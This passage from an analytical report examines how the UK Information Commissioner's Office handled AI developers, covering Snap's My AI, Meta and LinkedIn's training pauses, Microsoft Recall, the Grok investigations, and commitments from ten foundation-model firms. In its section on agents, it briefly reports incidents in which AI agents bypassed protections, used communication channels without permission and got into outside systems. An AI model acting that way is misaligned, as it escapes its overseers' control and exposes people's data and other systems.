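This approach is hard to reconcile with what the ICO said in 2024, when it doubted the comparison with search engines and treated a developer's intentions as largely irrelevant. Jameson found that UK and EU guidance broadly agreed by October 2026 but still differed on special category data. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the ICO, so a developer that releases the same model in Britain and the EU may need a separate legal justification for each.

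## Did the warnings change what developers do?

Developers changed some practices after the ICO intervened. Mostly they explained more clearly how they used people's data and made it easier to object. A few postponed training or a product launch. But developers kept training models on personal data, and by October 2026 none of the main cases had ended in a fine or a final enforcement notice.

### Snap's chatbot

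Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched the chatbot My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April. According to its *Other decisions* (2024), the ICO opened an investigation in June over concerns that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to people's data.

The case concerned two duties under the UK GDPR. Under article 35, an organisation must assess high-risk uses of personal data in writing. Under article 36, it must consult the ICO before going ahead if the assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce. In its decision, the ICO (2024) noted that Snap had appeared to accept in each of the first four versions of its assessment that My AI would pose a high risk to users aged 13 to 17 without measures to reduce it.

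On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which tells a company what the ICO intends to order and lets it respond. The order would have stopped Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it wrote a new assessment and the Commissioner confirmed in writing that the assessment complied with the law. In the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), Edwards said the provisional findings suggested a "worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users.

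A preliminary notice doesn't bind the company, so My AI stayed available while Snap argued its case. By the end of November, Snap had given the ICO a new assessment, which Pinsent Masons describe as significantly improved. The ICO closed the case in May 2024, concluding that Snap had met article 35 and had not breached article 36, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*.

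The threat of a ban led Snap to produce a better assessment in less than two months. But by then My AI had been open to all Snapchat users, including children, for seven months. A better assessment also doesn't show that the chatbot became safer.

When the ICO (2024) announced the outcome, Stephen Almond called the case a "warning shot for industry" and mentioned fines. The result may have reassured other companies more than the warning worried them. Decision Marketing presented the result as a lucky escape for Snap in its headline, *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*.

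### Meta and LinkedIn

The ICO's next two cases involved companies that wanted to train models on their own users' posts, and it used no formal powers in either case.

In June 2024 Meta was preparing to train generative AI on adults' public posts, photographs and comments on Facebook and Instagram. The ICO asked it to pause in the UK, and Meta did. In September Meta said it would go ahead, after simplifying its objection form and giving people longer to use it. Almond responded that the ICO had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

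A week later LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, suspended training on its UK users' data after the ICO raised concerns. *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, a note by the law firm RPC, lists what the ICO wanted from any company planning such training, including simpler ways to object, clear opt-outs and plain-language explanations. RPC expected LinkedIn to start again, perhaps in a different form, after more talks with the ICO. LinkedIn resumed training in November 2025, using people's data unless they opted out.

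LinkedIn's UK users thus gained a delay of more than a year. After that, both companies could still use the data of anyone who didn't opt out, and most people probably never look at such settings. An opt-out also works poorly for people who appear in someone else's posts. If the teacher in Leeds objected to Meta's training, her objection might not cover her sister's Facebook post describing the teacher's epilepsy.

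### Microsoft, and a caution to Apple and Google

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that saves frequent screenshots so that people can search for what they have seen on their computers. Within days the ICO said it was making enquiries with Microsoft. In June Microsoft made Recall optional, required users to prove their identity before opening it, and postponed its release.

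These were real changes to the product, but the ICO can't take all the credit. Security researchers had shown how easily malicious software could copy the stored screenshots, and Microsoft would have had to respond to their findings anyway.

The ICO's caution over AI-written summaries of phone notifications also had little visible effect. In *Apple, Google, others get UK data protection caution over AI chat summaries*, Hersey (2025) reported on 31 January that developers could face enforcement even if the AI ran on the phone and only its owner saw the summary. Apple had suspended its summaries of news alerts two weeks earlier, after the BBC complained that some were false.

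### Grok and the reach of UK law

The ICO chose to formally investigate Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In January 2026, people's use of Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images caused an international outcry. In February, while Edwards was still in charge, the ICO opened investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe, and X.AI, which develops Grok.

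*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO is examining how the companies used personal data in relation to Grok, and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and video. A photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal data, so editing it uses her data even though the resulting image is fake.

X restricted the editing of images of real people in mid-January, after governments had protested and Ofcom had opened an investigation. The ICO's investigation began later, so it can't have caused that change. The ICO was still investigating on 8 October, eight months after it started. If it finds a serious breach, a promise of clearer privacy notices would hardly be enough to settle the matter.

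X.AI is an American company, and the Clearview AI litigation concerned whether the ICO could act against such companies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned the ruling that Clearview was outside the ICO's jurisdiction. It held that UK data protection law can cover a foreign company that scrapes UK residents' photographs to help its customers monitor people's behaviour, even if those customers are foreign police forces. Clearview appealed.

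The ruling makes little difference to chatbots that people in Britain use, because the law already applies to foreign companies that offer services there. It could matter for a company that scrapes British websites but sells nothing in Britain. Even then, the ICO would have to show that the company's work involved monitoring people, and training a language model may not involve monitoring.

### Eleven developers under supervision

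After dealing with Snap, Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft one at a time, the ICO set up a programme in 2025 to supervise the main developers of foundation models together. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on how likely they were to break the rules, how much of the UK market they had, and whether they trained on higher-risk data.

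One of the 11 was xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of the company after opening the Grok investigation, presumably because it is awkward to discuss voluntary improvements with a company it may have to fine.

The ICO announced the results for the other ten on 8 October 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Edwards had left by then. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said the office had secured "real commitments" that would help people understand and control how developers use their data.

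The ICO's announcement covered changes that the ten had "made, or committed to make", in the words that DIGIT reported. They included clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. This wording combines finished work with promises, and Privacy Laws & Business gives details for only two companies:

- **Anthropic** was updating its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain each purpose for which it uses personal data while developing a model. It is unclear whether it had finished.
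- **Apple** promised to revise its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, the written record of the three-part test. It said it would add the purposes for which it uses training data, its safety measures, and the filters that keep some material out.

Privacy Laws & Business names the other eight companies but doesn't describe what each one changed or promised. It's unclear from the

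 article whether, for example, OpenAI had already improved its process for erasure requests or had only agreed to do so.

Anthropic's change could help people like the teacher, who may never have used a chatbot. But she would first have to suspect that Anthropic held her forum post and then look for the policy. Apple's revised assessment could help the ICO check the company's reasoning, though the law doesn't require companies to publish these assessments.

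The ICO admitted in October that current training practices make compliance technically difficult, so a developer could keep every promise it had made and still fail to comply. For instance, clearer privacy policies don't stop people from extracting personal data from a model, and Poireault reports that the ICO was worried by growing evidence that people can do this. The ICO noted that training data taken from the internet may include email signatures and passwords, which criminals could use to break into other systems.

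The ICO hoped that better technical safeguards would eventually ease the problem. Meanwhile, it said it was monitoring whether the ten kept their commitments and would intervene if companies exposed people to avoidable harm.

### AI agents

The ICO began work on AI agents while many of their uses were still unproven. In January 2026, while Edwards was still in office, it published a 68-page report on them. William Malcolm, its executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, discussed the findings in Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*. He expected people's own agents to buy goods, book flights and help with household finances, which would give the agents access to a great deal of personal data.

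The ICO used imagined scenarios to explore the risks of AI agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), one scenario involved agents that don't work very well, and another involved agents that work as designed but still threaten privacy. An agent might book the right medical appointment, for example, but send the patient's whole history to a clinic that needed only a name and a time.

In the *Innovation opportunities* chapter of the same report, the ICO wrote that agents "must never take actions that break the law". It offered developers advice and a place in its sandbox to help them comply, and promised workshops with industry.

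By October the ICO had made enquiries about actual incidents with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used communication channels without permission, and got into outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nevinson said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

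These enquiries were less formal than the Grok investigations. They also came after the agents had acted, so the January report had evidently not prevented the incidents.

The ICO's call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November 2026. A week earlier, the ICO had published *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on the use of chatbots and agents in online advertising. It also covers the sensitive facts that companies may infer about people. An advertiser might guess that someone who asks a chatbot about seizures has epilepsy, even if she hasn't said so.

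### Few sanctions, many promises

Critics of the ICO think it has relied too much on persuasion. In November 2025 more than 70 organisations, lawyers and academics asked the House of Commons science and technology committee to hold an inquiry into the ICO, in a letter coordinated by the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation. They complained of a collapse in enforcement. Their main example was the ICO's decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak of details about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The letter is therefore only indirect evidence about how the ICO treated AI developers.

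The record on AI, however, gives them some support. The ICO's only formal notice in the completed cases was the preliminary one against Snap, which never became an order. The AI strategy that Edwards launched in June 2025 planned formal audits only for police forces, as Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* points out. Unless the ICO also inspects developers' systems, it must rely heavily on what they choose to tell it about their training data.

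Many of the promises were also to do things the law already required. Twenty-two months after Almond's complaint about transparency, some of the largest companies in the world were still promising to explain better how they used people's data.

The ICO replies that counting investigations and fines is the wrong way to judge a regulator. Bishop and colleagues describe the ICO's emphasis on changing behaviour and preventing harm, and Edwards had defended his approach in the same way. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), the ICO credited its work with changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. It estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and said that these users would benefit.

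The 18 million figure is an estimate of how many people use AI. It doesn't measure how many use the products that changed, or how much better protected they are. Someone who uses only ChatGPT is presumably included, although OpenAI was not one of the three companies. The figure also leaves out people who don't use AI but whose posts developers have copied, and who are the least likely to find out. The ICO published it nearly nine months before announcing the ten developers' commitments, so it can't reflect their effect.

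The better argument for the ICO's approach is that it was faster. Meta and LinkedIn paused their training soon after the ICO raised concerns, whereas the Clearview case was still in the courts nearly four years after the ICO fined the company. If the ICO had issued enforcement notices to Meta and LinkedIn, the companies could have appealed and might have kept training during the case. A quick pause was more useful than a court victory years later to people who wanted to object before a company used their posts.

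But persuasion works best when a company loses little by agreeing. Meta and LinkedIn could simplify a form or wait a few months without giving up the data of most of their users. The ICO has not shown that it can persuade a developer to discard a valuable model or stop scraping the web, and its own account of the technical difficulties suggests that full compliance might require changes that large.

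The lack of contested cases also means that no tribunal has ruled on whether the ICO is right about how the legitimate interests test applies to training, so developers that disagree with the ICO can still hope that a judge would side with them. The Grok investigations might lead to such a ruling, but they are mainly about the images that Grok produces, and a tribunal could decide that dispute without ruling on whether xAI was entitled to train on people's posts.
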